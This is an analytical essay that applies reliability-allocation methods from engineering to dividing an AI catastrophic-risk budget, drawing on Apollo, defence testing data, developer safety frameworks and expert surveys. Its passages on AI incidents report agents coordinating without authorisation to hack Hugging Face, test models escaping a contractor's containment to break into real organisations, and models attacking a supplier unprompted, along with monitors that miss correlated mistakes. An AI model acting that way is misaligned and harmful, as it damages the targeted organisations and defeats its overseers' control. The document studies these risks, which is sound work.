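Duplicating subsystem 3 would achieve much more. If the two copies are independent, the system's reliability rises to 0.951, and with a beta factor of 10 per cent it is still 0.945. But the two copies together would break down 6.8 times per thousand hours, doubling this subsystem's repair work, and the second copy would add weight and cost. Common-cause failures matter little here because the goal is modest, but they would determine whether the system could meet a goal of one failure in 10,000.

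Any of these changes can make earlier test results obsolete. A correction may introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini argue that for software, only a long run without failures can give confidence in the correction. They also found that testing and repair bring diminishing returns. When testers of one command and control system had corrected faults after 40 failures, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units of running time. After 130 failures it was 1,054, less than four times as long, although the accumulated testing time had grown almost twelvefold. Testing reveals large faults early, so the remaining ones take longer to find and matter less.

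If no redesign is good enough, the handbook's last resort is to discuss trade-offs with the customer, who may accept a lower goal or give up some performance.

### How often US defence systems meet their goals

Programmes often seem to stop this loop before the system meets its reliability goal. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) gives figures from DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing. Of 170 systems DOT&E had overseen since 1985, 30 per cent had not demonstrated their required reliability. In the fiscal year 2011 review, 9 of 15 systems fell short.

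*Summary of the National Research Council Report on "Reliability Growth"* (2015) states that half of the 52 major systems that DOT&E reported on to Congress between 2006 and 2011 missed their reliability thresholds, yet all 52 went into full-rate production. It attributes this to the perceived urgency of getting new technology to the troops. Slides by Fries about the report add that missed requirements lead to delays and expensive redesigns, so some of these programmes probably did the engineering later and at a higher price.

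These percentages count systems that failed to demonstrate their reliability, but short tests can misjudge a system in either direction. Suppose a system must average at least 100 hours between failures, and assessors judge it by its average over a 300-hour test. A system that exactly meets the requirement has a 35 per cent chance of failing four or more times and so appearing to fall short. A system that really averages only 60 hours has a 27 per cent chance of appearing to pass.

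The record also does not show how much allocation contributed to the missed goals. A programme can miss its goal because someone gave the hardest work to the wrong team, because the system goal was unrealistic, or because testing began too late. A better allocation formula would help only in the first case.

### Apollo

NASA's crew-safety goal for the Apollo programme was a probability of 0.999 that the astronauts would return alive. NASA flew 11 Apollo crews between 1968 and 1972, and all of them returned alive, although three astronauts had died in a fire during a ground test in January 1967.

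Eleven flights without a loss are far too few to confirm the goal. Solving (1 − p)¹¹ = 0.05 gives a 95 per cent upper bound of 24 per cent on the probability of losing a crew on a flight. NASA would have needed about 3,000 flights without a loss to show that the probability was no more than 0.1 per cent.

Of the Apollo missions, Apollo 13 came closest to being lost in flight, because a failure spread through redundant equipment. The service module, which supplied the spacecraft on the way to the Moon, had two main oxygen tanks and three fuel cells. In April 1970 one tank exploded and the damage made the other leak. Without oxygen, all three fuel cells stopped. Multiplying the two tanks' failure probabilities would not have accounted for this event, because the second tank failed as a result of the first.

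The crew survived in the lunar module, which NASA had built for landing on the Moon. It was an effective backup because it had its own oxygen, batteries and engine, and so shared little with the damaged equipment.

NASA's redesign used several of the handbook's remedies. Engineers removed the stirring fans from the oxygen tanks, which simplified the tanks and eliminated wiring that could ignite. They also added a battery and a third oxygen tank. The new tank had a valve that could isolate it and was in a different part of the service module, where an explosion in one of the original two was less likely to reach it. The block diagram would have been the same with all three tanks side by side, but one explosion might then have destroyed them all.

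## AI hazards as subsystems: definition and independence

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) already treat AI risk as a budget to divide. They start from a risk tolerance, the total risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems, which they prefer to state as a probability times a severity per unit of time. A developer may then divide this budget among capabilities. For instance, a developer that wants a model to write better code might allocate more of the budget to AI-enabled cyberattacks.

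Experts would consider each capability's expected benefits and the developer's priorities when advising on the division. None of the five engineering methods accounts for benefits, because a truck needs all of its subsystems. A developer can leave a capability out, so it makes sense to ask whether its benefit justifies its risk. But much of the benefit goes to the developer and its customers, while other people bear much of the risk.

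Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the total acceptable risk, as the FAA does for aircraft. They describe one in a billion per flight hour as the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, but that is the limit for a single failure condition, and the British authority assumed an aircraft had a hundred of them. A regulator who used the same figure as the total for AI would set a limit a hundred times stricter than the one for aircraft.

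### Limits for data, hardware and models

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, divide the risk of a single AI system among its datasets, its hardware and its models. They define risk as expected harm, the sum of each possible outcome's harm times its probability. Each component has its own risk limit, and the three limits add up to the total. Nobody can observe the three risks directly, so a monitoring program estimates them from the system's behaviour and restricts the use of data, hardware or models to keep each risk within its limit.

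Banerjee and Raju don't claim that the three components are independent, or that behaviour alone can reveal which one caused a problem. Where components interact, the rating procedure includes the effect in the three components' shares, so the choice of procedure can decide whether a system passes. Suppose a hazardous dataset adds 1 unit of expected harm with an ordinary model, a powerful model adds 2 units with ordinary data, and the two together add 9, of which 6 come from the interaction. The limits are 5 units for data and 5 for models. The system passes if the procedure splits the interaction equally, which gives data 4 units and models 5, but fails if it assigns all 6 units to either one.

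| Who is charged for the interaction | Data risk (limit 5) | Model risk (limit 5) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset | 7 | 2 | Data over its limit |
| The model | 1 | 8 | Model over its limit |
| Half each | 4 | 5 | Both within their limits |

The system and its total risk are the same in every row. Banerjee and Raju call their three-part division a restricted first approximation. They allow for more components, such as human oversight, and for separate interaction terms.

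### The missing total

Both proposals need a total, and developers have not published one. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' safety frameworks, which are policies explaining how a company will manage catastrophic risks. On defining a risk tolerance, nine of the companies scored below 10 per cent, while Meta scored 22 per cent, OpenAI 16 and xAI 13.

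No framework combined a probability with a severity. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars, but does not make clear how likely such harm must be to be unacceptable. xAI sets its threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, uses more than 50 deaths or $1 billion. In reliability terms, the developers have not agreed on what counts as a failure, which engineers settle before they divide a reliability goal among subsystems.

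The scoring is strict. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from the proposal by Campos and colleagues, and several people worked on both papers. The scores also cover only published frameworks, so a company could have an internal tolerance and get no credit for it. But the finding that no framework gives a probability together with a severity doesn't depend on how the criteria are weighted.

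In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the framework they had scored, and it seems no one has published a newer scoring on the same criteria. More recent reviews describe a similar gap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that frameworks define their risk tiers and thresholds differently, and Jackson and colleagues describe the thresholds as still largely qualitative or based on capabilities. Phrases such as "meaningful uplift" for someone building a biological weapon describe a concern without giving a number that could be divided.

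### What would count as a subsystem

Even if a regulator set a total risk limit, such as a 1 per cent chance per year of an AI catastrophe, it would still have to choose what to divide the limit among. It could divide it among routes to catastrophe, including misuse, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. It could also divide the limit among models or developers.

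Routes fit the series model fairly well, because any one of them is enough to cause a catastrophe. But failure usually means that a part stops doing its job, as when a gearbox breaks. In a misuse route, the safeguards fail while the model does what its user asked. Jackson and colleagues treat a model's capabilities as sources of risk, because harm also depends on what attackers do and how vulnerable their targets are.

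Under equal apportionment, the simplest rule, each hazard's share of the system goal depends on how many hazards are listed. Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored cover two to four kinds of risk. A list of four could contain cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A regulator could reasonably split the weapons into four entries. It could also split loss of control, since OpenAI tracks four subcategories of autonomy risk separately.

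| List of routes | Entries | Total share for loss of control | Allowed probability per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four broad routes | 4 | 25% | 0.25% |
| Weapons split into four | 7 | 14% | 0.14% |
| Loss of control split into four | 7 | 57% | 0.57% |
| Both split | 10 | 40% | 0.40% |

Loss of control gets four times as much under the third list as under the second, although the hazards have not changed.

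Dividing by developer creates a different problem, because each share depends on how many developers are counted. The twelve companies with published frameworks would each get 8.3 per cent of the total allowed risk. Stelling and colleagues name eight more developers without a published framework, of which six promised one and two, Alibaba and DeepSeek, never made that promise. Including all eight would lower each share to 5 per cent, so the original twelve would each lose 40 per cent of their allowance. If the regulator divided by model instead, a company with five models and eleven single-model competitors would get five sixteenths of the total. Companies would then have a reason to count versions of one model as separate models.

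A new entrant also adds risk, which redrawing a block diagram does not. A regulator can't refuse a new AI developer unless it has the power to license developers, whereas a truck's designer can decline to add a sixth subsystem. The regulator could fix the number of shares in advance, as aviation did, but if it planned for 20 shares and there were 30 developers, the permitted total would be one and a half times what it intended.

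Each of the four routes can also involve any of the twelve developers, which makes 48 combinations. A single attack could involve models from two companies, and if both count it, the same catastrophe is counted twice in the budget.

No list of routes is likely to be complete. Nuclear and aerospace engineers can usually specify how their systems fail, but Jackson and colleagues argue that this isn't true of general-purpose AI used in open-ended environments. None of the twelve developers scored above 10 per cent for processes to identify new kinds of risk. If the listed routes use the whole 1 per cent budget and an unlisted route has a risk of 0.5 per cent, the real total is up to 1.5 per cent. A regulator could reserve part of the budget for unlisted routes, but it would have to guess how much.

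### Module counts and importance factors

AGREE's module count made some sense for electronics with tubes, because the modules were similar and each could fail separately. AI hazards have no obvious equivalent to modules, since a language model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, don't fail one at a time.

For a misuse route, an engineer might count the steps an attacker has to complete, but more steps usually make the attack less likely to succeed. If each step succeeds half the time, a three-step attack works 12.5 per cent of the time and a six-step attack 1.6 per cent. AGREE would give the longer route twice the allowance, although it is one-eighth as likely to succeed.

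Amount of use is a better candidate, since doubling the users probably about doubles the opportunities for misuse. It would favour the largest companies, though, and it would miss hazards that arise before a model has public users, as several incidents in 2026 did.

The importance factor has a clearer meaning. For a set of safeguards, it would be the probability that a breach leads to a catastrophe. Most breaches are harmless, so this probability could be very low. Suppose it is one in a thousand, and the route is allowed a 0.25 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year. Safeguards can fail many times a year, but AGREE assumes that a subsystem fails at most once per mission. Under that assumption, even if a breach were certain, it would contribute only a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe, so the safeguards would appear to need no reliability goal. With a thousand breaches, each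 independently carrying the one-in-a-thousand risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63 per cent. The 0.25 per cent limit allows only about 2.5 breaches per year.

A model's importance also depends on which other models an attacker can use. Suppose an attack has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding with either of two models. Withdrawing one leaves the risk at 1 per cent, so each developer can say that its own model adds nothing. The two contributions then add up to zero, although the total risk is 1 per cent. The models are redundant parts for the attacker, and the attack becomes impossible only if both are unavailable.

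Stelling and colleagues found this reasoning in clauses of OpenAI's policy and Anthropic's earlier one that let the company judge its safeguards partly by what competitors do. Anthropic's version said that if another developer released dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, the additional risk from Anthropic would be small, and it might lower its requirements. A regulator that used importance factors of this kind could approve every developer separately and still exceed its limit on total risk.

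### When models make the same mistakes

Models from different companies could fail independently if they were different enough. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, by chance | Same wrong answer, observed |
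|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Accuracy had a larger effect than a shared maker on Helm, but a smaller one than a shared maker or basic design on HuggingFace. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

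These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so they are not beta factors. An engineer combining safeguards needs to know how often both are wrong. Two models that each miss 10 per cent of questions could both miss 1 per cent, as independence predicts, or 8 per cent, and the agreement rate could be 60 per cent in either case. Agreement above chance also doesn't prove that the models share a defect, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. School-style questions may also be a poor guide to dangerous behaviour.

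A second experiment by Kim and colleagues comes closer to measuring joint failure. They had 20 language models rate job applicants, then simulated firms that each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, roughly 60 times the 0.3 per cent (0.75²⁰) expected if the firms had chosen independently. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, in which case rejecting them was correct.

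Shared mistakes matter most when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates less accurate models, because it accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the same one. Suppose a working model makes a dangerous mistake on one task in 1,000, and its monitor misses one mistake in 50 during general tests. If the two failures are independent, multiplying their rates gives one undetected mistake in 50,000 tasks. If the monitor shares the model's weaknesses and misses half of its mistakes, the rate is one in 2,000.

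### Seven hundred agents in one attack

In July 2026, many AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own) run by OpenAI spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the agents as coordinating through a shared message board that nobody had authorised.

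OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another. Around 700 of them took part, according to *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary on noze's company blog.

The evidence for dependence is the agents' coordination. Agents that exchange messages can influence one another, so a failure in one can spread, as it did between the two pumps sharing a load. The number of attackers alone doesn't prove dependence, because about 700 of the 1,200 agents would also have attacked if each had independently had a 58 per cent chance of doing so.

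Testing agents one at a time could therefore give a badly misleading attack rate. If one isolated agent in 1,000 would begin such an attack, 1,200 independent agents would produce one or two attackers. If those attackers can recruit other agents, there could be hundreds. An allocation that gave each agent a share of the allowed risk would treat the agents as independent when they behave as a group.

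### One contractor, four developers

Another series of incidents had a common cause outside the companies that developed the models. Irregular, an Israeli firm, tests models for several developers before release. During its tests, models from four developers gained access to the internet and broke into the systems of real organisations.

In August 2026, Irregular described the incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). It declined to say whether the flaw had affected other clients. Google then confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems during tests in May. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular has confirmed a single issue behind the breaches at all four labs. The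 Hugging Face attack was a separate event.

Constantin argues that the incidents were more a problem of managing a supplier than of four companies losing control of four models. This is right about the missing containment but doesn't fully explain what the models did next. According to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said the models made things worse by acting in powerful and unexpected ways. The harm required both the contractor's error and the models' behaviour. Since models from four developers attacked real systems under similar conditions, their behaviour may also be correlated.

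The incidents also show how hard it is to calculate a failure rate. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, or about one in 47,000 runs. But all three involved Irregular's environment, so the rate there must have been higher than the average, which predicts little about a test run elsewhere. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the incidents involved two released models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, and an internal research model. A regulator that kept a separate record for each model would have counted one contractor's error against all three models.

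### What shared causes do to the arithmetic

If each developer's total risk stays the same, sharing a contractor makes it less likely that at least one developer has a failure but more likely that several do. Suppose four developers each have a 2 per cent chance per year of a serious containment failure during tests. In the second column, half of each developer's risk comes from a contractor whose error affects all four.

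| | Independent failures | Half the risk from a shared contractor |
|---|---|---|
| A particular developer has a failure | 2% | 2% |
| At least one developer has a failure | 7.8% | 4.9% |
| All four have a failure | 1 in 6 million | 1 in 100 |

The four probabilities add up to 8 per cent in both cases, and the chance of at least one failure is lower than that. A regulator can therefore add the probabilities of separate hazards without knowing how they depend on one another. The sum can overstate the chance of at least one failure but not understate it, provided that the list of hazards is complete and each probability includes the effects of other models, agents and contractors.

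Expected harm is even easier to add. Ten hazards that each have a 1 per cent chance per year of causing $10 billion in damage have a combined expected cost of $1 billion a year, whether or not they are independent. The likelihood of extreme losses, however, depends on how the hazards are related. The chance that at least five happen in the same year is about 1 in 40 million if they are independent, whereas hazards that always happen together have a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. Adding the expected costs also gives too low a total if simultaneous disasters overwhelm the emergency services and each does more damage than it would alone.

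The evidence undermines the case for multiplying failure probabilities. A developer may protect a model with several safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use, and restricting some functions to approved customers. If the developer multiplies the safeguards' failure probabilities, the result may be far too low. In the earlier example of two safeguards, a beta factor of 10 per cent raised the joint failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 925.

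Attackers increase this difference because they can try repeatedly. With a thousand independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 10 per cent at the first rate and 66 per cent at the second. A determined attacker also learns from each attempt, so even the higher figure may be too low. Equipment failures seldom involve an opponent looking for the one condition that defeats every safeguard.

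The July attack suggests that rates measured on one system in isolation are also doubtful. Jackson and colleagues warn that examining capabilities separately can underestimate or overestimate risk. An agent may be more dangerous in a group than alone, and a test may make a model look more dangerous than it is if real targets are well defended.

### The case for near independence

Some AI hazards may still be close to independent. A terrorist group planning a biological attack and a company losing control of an internal model would involve different people, triggers and safeguards. Jackson and colleagues report that the ways AI increases the danger vary even among cyberattack scenarios. A common factor, such as more capable models, may be necessary for several hazards but not sufficient to cause any of them.

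Suppose, for example, that there is a 50 per cent chance that models become capable enough to make two catastrophes possible, and that each then has a 2 per cent chance of happening, independently of the other. Each has an overall probability of 1 per cent. The probability of both is 1 in 5,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 if the two were independent overall. But the probability of at least one is 1.98 per cent instead of 1.99, so the two hazards can be treated as independent when dividing a total budget.

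The answer changes if the shared condition is rare but decisive. Suppose it has a 2 per cent chance of occurring, and each catastrophe then follows half the time. Each catastrophe still has a probability of 1 per cent, but the probability of both is 0.5 per cent. A theft that gave many attackers the same powerful model might be such a condition. Another might be a race in which each company weakens its safeguards because a competitor has done so, which the clauses about competitors would permit.

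The contractor's error also suggests a way to reduce dependence. All of the incidents in Anthropic's review involved one testing partner, so a developer that spreads its tests across several partners limits what a single mistake can affect. Using different language models could also help, since two models on HuggingFace that were both wrong still gave different answers more than half the time. In the N-version experiment, separate programs likewise helped a great deal, but much less than they would have if they had failed independently.

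A regulator could give each known shared cause its own entry in the budget. In the example with four developers, the contractor would get an allowance of 1 per cent and each developer would get 1 per cent for its own failures. The total would be 5 per cent instead of 8. This works when somebody can name the cause in advance, but Irregular's role became public only after the incidents.

For more complicated connections, Jackson and colleagues discuss Bayesian networks, diagrams that give the probability of each event for every combination of the events that influence it. They can represent an attack whose later steps depend on earlier ones, although standard versions can't represent feedback loops. Someone also has to supply a probability for every combination, which means 1,024 probabilities for an event with ten yes-or-no influences.

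## Failure rates, ratings and costs for AI hazards

To divide a limit on catastrophic AI risk among hazards, the ARINC method would need the current rate of each hazard, the feasibility method would need ratings for each hazard, and cost-weighted allocation would need the cost of each reduction. People have counted many harms from AI, but hardly any catastrophic ones.

### Harms with counts and harms without

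The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. A separate OECD monitor counted 435 incidents in one month at the start of 2026 and has recently averaged more than 300 a month, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. At 300 a month, the OECD monitor would count 3,600 incidents a year, about ten times the database's 2025 total.

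The common entries are incidents short of catastrophe. Around half of the reported incidents involve systems that generate images, voices or video, and the proportion involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose between 2021 and 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository. The repository uses language models to sort the incidents because people can no longer read them all, according to its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also publish cases of misuse they have found. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI insurance, warns that counts of these cases depend on how much a company invests in detection and include harms the company prevented.

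Counting incidents by the date they were added to a database can also mislead. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, but some came from editors working through older reports, and one cluster came from a concentrated search of reporting from Kosovo (Atherton, 2026). An apparent surge in incidents over those months would therefore partly reflect what the editors chose to work on.

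Undercounting doesn't affect an ARINC allocation if it is equal across hazards, because only the ratios matter. But undercounting of AI harms is very uneven. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters between a harm and a database entry. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, record it and report it, and the database's maintainers must then find the report and judge it to be within scope. If 90 per cent of cases of one harm pass each filter, 53 per cent reach the database, compared with 12 per cent for a harm with a 70 per cent pass rate. If the two harms were equally common, the first would appear 4.5 times as frequent as the second.

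Incident databases are most likely to include sudden, dramatic harms to English-speaking consumers and least likely to include slow or diffuse harms. The framework also mentions terrorism-related incidents that governments suppress for national security. Their absence is a serious gap for anyone estimating the risk of an AI-assisted attack. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, reports that databases built on media coverage overrepresent large companies from English-speaking countries.

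An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure, such as the number of users or hours of use. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes a separate measure of exposure for each kind of harm, with corrections for reporting delays and bursts of public attention. Dividing by exposure can reverse a trend. Incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 55 per cent in 2025, but if use doubled over the same period, incidents per unit of use fell by 22 per cent.

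The AI hazards that matter most here have no observed failure rates to divide among subsystems. Jackson and colleagues point out that the catastrophes their risk models describe have not happened, and that near misses are poorly documented. The absence of catastrophes proves little because the period is so short. ChatGPT brought language models to a wide public in November 2022. If we treat the nearly four years since then as a test without failures, the rule of three gives a 95 per cent upper bound of about 0.75 catastrophes per year, which is too high to rule out any estimate in serious use.

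### Building a rate from benchmarks and expert judgement

Analysts can instead break a catastrophe into steps and estimate each one. The most detailed public attempt is by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, who built models of nine kinds of cyberattack. In each model, the expected loss per year is

A · F · P · D

where A is the number of attackers, F the attempts each makes per year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds and D the damage from a success. P is itself a product over the steps of the attack. Each step's probability is conditional on the previous step having succeeded, so the method does not treat the steps as independent.

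For example, if 50 attackers each make 20 attempts a year, 2 per cent of attempts succeed and each success does $1 million of damage, the expected loss is $20 million a year. If AI raises each of the four factors by half, the loss rises about fivefold, to $101 million. Errors multiply in the same way, so an analyst who overstates every factor by half overstates the loss about fivefold.

Murray and colleagues first estimated each factor without AI, using case studies and intelligence on past attacks. They then linked the factors to two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), Cybench, with 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench, with 40 real software vulnerabilities. They told experts the hardest task an AI system could solve and asked them to estimate what attackers would achieve with such a system.

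The procedure takes a lot of expert time. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts worked on a single model, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. With ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates, each with a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their differences in a workshop and revised their figures. To cover all nine attacks, Murray and colleagues had a language model play five invented experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), covers the method.

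A benchmark score is only one input to such a calculation. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) object to treating such scores as measures of the risk itself. The link between score and risk is especially weak for steps that the benchmark tasks don't test. Murray and colleagues had no suitable benchmark for tricking employees into giving access, so they extrapolated from tests of technical skill.

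### How far the experts disagree

The nine experts' probability estimates were fairly close together. Their estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage varied much more, and the spread grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, which may explain part of the difference.

The experts' stated confidence was not a reliable guide to whose figures to use. Experts did not consistently give wider ranges when their estimates were far from the rest of the group's. The correlation between that distance and the width of the range was 0.08 for one expert and 0.8 for another. One expert's figure for a factor with AI was a third of its value without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the starting figure.

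The language model's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human estimates on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. For the ransomware attack, the human experts estimated an increase in total risk that was in places more than ten times the language model's estimate. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

Rates are easier to estimate for cyberattacks because there are past attacks to start from. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the largest recent exercise covering a wider range of hazards, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided a total probability of 100 per cent among five levels of harm. For 18 of the risks, their average estimate was at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within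 five years if nobody adds further safeguards. Catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

Forecasting tournaments have produced probabilities of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, about 30 to 1,000 times lower than 10 per cent. Much of the gap probably comes from definitions, because one tournament counted only events that killed 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that their experts rated only risks in their own fields, which may especially worry them. They add that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do.

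The published averages look more precise than the opinions behind them. For dangerous AI capabilities, the average is 21.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 16.9 to 26.4, but that interval describes uncertainty about the average, not the range of individual answers. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply on the probability of catastrophe, particularly for risks with no historical record.

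Adding the averages doesn't give the probability of at least one catastrophe either, since eighteen risks at 10 per cent total 180 per cent. The categories overlap, as an AI-assisted biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", and Saeri and colleagues expect catastrophes to be correlated. They did not ask for the probability of at least one.

A hazard's share of the allowance also depends on whether expert estimates are summarised by their median or their mean. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent. If the other hazards in a budget totalled 5 per cent, ARINC would allocate half of the allowance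 to this hazard using the median and about three quarters using the mean.

Developers' safety reports are harder still to use in a formula. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons had not been crossed, although Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That judgement doesn't supply an annual rate, and neither does a rating of "low". When the other hazards total 0.001 per year, a "low" hazard gets half of the allowance if "low" means 1 in 1,000 per year, but only about 1 per cent if it means 1 in 100,000.

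### Rates that change within a year

ARINC's usual form also assumes that each rate stays constant, but the capabilities behind AI hazards change within months. In 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved about 20 per cent of the Cybench tasks, and seven months later Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved about 60 per cent. In September 2026, The Next Web reported on simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute that tested whether models would attack a software supplier without being asked to. GPT-5.6 Sol completed such an attack in 6.3 per cent of runs. A pre-release version of the newer GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, did so in 29.2 per cent.

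Neither figure measures how often real harm occurs, and defences also improve. Jackson and colleagues note that attackers and defenders change their methods from month to month, while most risk models describe a single moment.

The mathematics can handle a changing rate. If the rate at time s is λ(s), the probability of getting through a period t without a catastrophe is

R(t) = e^(−∫₀ᵗ λ(s) ds)

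If a rate doubles every four months, it ends the year at eight times its starting value, and the expected number of events over the year is 3.4 times what a constant rate would give. If the rate halves every four months because defences are improving, the expected number is 0.42 times the constant-rate figure. The expected number of events in a year can therefore differ by a factor of eight for the same rate measured in January, depending on the trend, which someone has to forecast.

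Each hazard's share of the total rate stays the same only if all the rates grow at the same pace. If three hazards start with equal rates and one doubles every four months while the other two stay constant, its share rises from 33 to 80 per cent in a year.

An invented example shows how changing one estimate affects the other hazards. A regulator allows a total of 0.002 catastrophes per year. Experts first estimate annual rates of 0.001 for a biological attack, 0.0001 for loss of control and 0.01 for a cyberattack. Six months later, they lower the cyberattack estimate to 0.001.

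| Hazard | First estimate | Share | Allowed per year | Revised estimate | Share | Allowed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | 0.001 | 9% | 0.00018 | 0.001 | 48% | 0.00095 |
| Loss of control | 0.0001 | 1% | 0.000018 | 0.0001 | 5% | 0.000095 |
| Cyberattack | 0.01 | 90% | 0.0018 | 0.001 | 48% | 0.00095 |

The people responsible for preventing a biological attack must cut the risk by 82 per cent under the first allocation but only 5 per cent under the second, although nothing about biological attacks has changed. Estimates of the increase in ransomware risk already differed by more than tenfold between the human experts and the language model. Replacing one panel with another might therefore be enough to produce the revision, without any real improvement in cybersecurity.

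Recalculating the shares frequently would keep them current, but participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that the field has the resources to keep up. Frequent recalculation would also change developers' targets during a training run.

Campos and colleagues propose that developers prepare for changes by setting pairs of thresholds, one for a measured capability and one for the safeguards required once a model reaches it. For example, if a model can solve a certain hacking task, its safeguards might have to stop 99 per cent of attempted misuse instead of 90 per cent. If the more capable model makes each unblocked attempt ten times as dangerous, the tenfold reduction in unblocked attempts keeps the risk the same. The method doesn't require a constant rate, but someone still has to estimate how much more dangerous the model has become.

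### Ratings reward ignorance

The feasibility-of-objectives method needs no failure rates, so it seems better suited to hazards without a failure record. Its four ratings can be adapted to AI safeguards. Intricacy becomes the number of routes and actors the safeguards must cover, and state of the art becomes how immature the safeguards are. Performance time is the fraction of the year they must work, and environment is how hostile the conditions are, including how hard attackers try to defeat the safeguards.

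The ratings below are invented, in that order, and the total limit is again 0.002 per year.

| Hazard | Ratings | Product | Share | Allowed per year | Allowed under ARINC, first estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | 5, 5, 10, 7 | 1,750 | 16% | 0.00032 | 0.00018 |
| Loss of control | 9, 10, 10, 8 | 7,200 | 65% | 0.00130 | 0.000018 |
| Cyberattack | 6, 4, 10, 9 | 2,160 | 19% | 0.00039 | 0.0018 |

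Loss of control gets the largest allowance because people understand it least and have the fewest proven safeguards against it. This allowance is 72 times its allowance under ARINC and 13 times the experts' estimate of the present risk. The exact figures are arbitrary because they come from multiplying ratings that only show an order, but loss of control would probably get the largest allowance under any reasonable set of ratings.

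There is a case for accepting this result. A goal that nobody can meet does not make anyone safer, and developers may ignore a whole set of limits if one of them is impossible to meet. If safeguards against cyberattacks are mature, a strict goal for cyberattacks will soon reduce the risk. A strict goal for loss of control might produce only paperwork, because no one can yet show whether a developer has met it.

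This argument is convincing for a missile, which cannot work without its guidance unit, but a developer can leave a capability out of an AI system. Saeri and colleagues suggest that a catastrophic risk with no effective remedy might call for restricting deployment, a moratorium on development or measures to help society adapt. The feasibility method has no such option because it assumes that every subsystem will be built.

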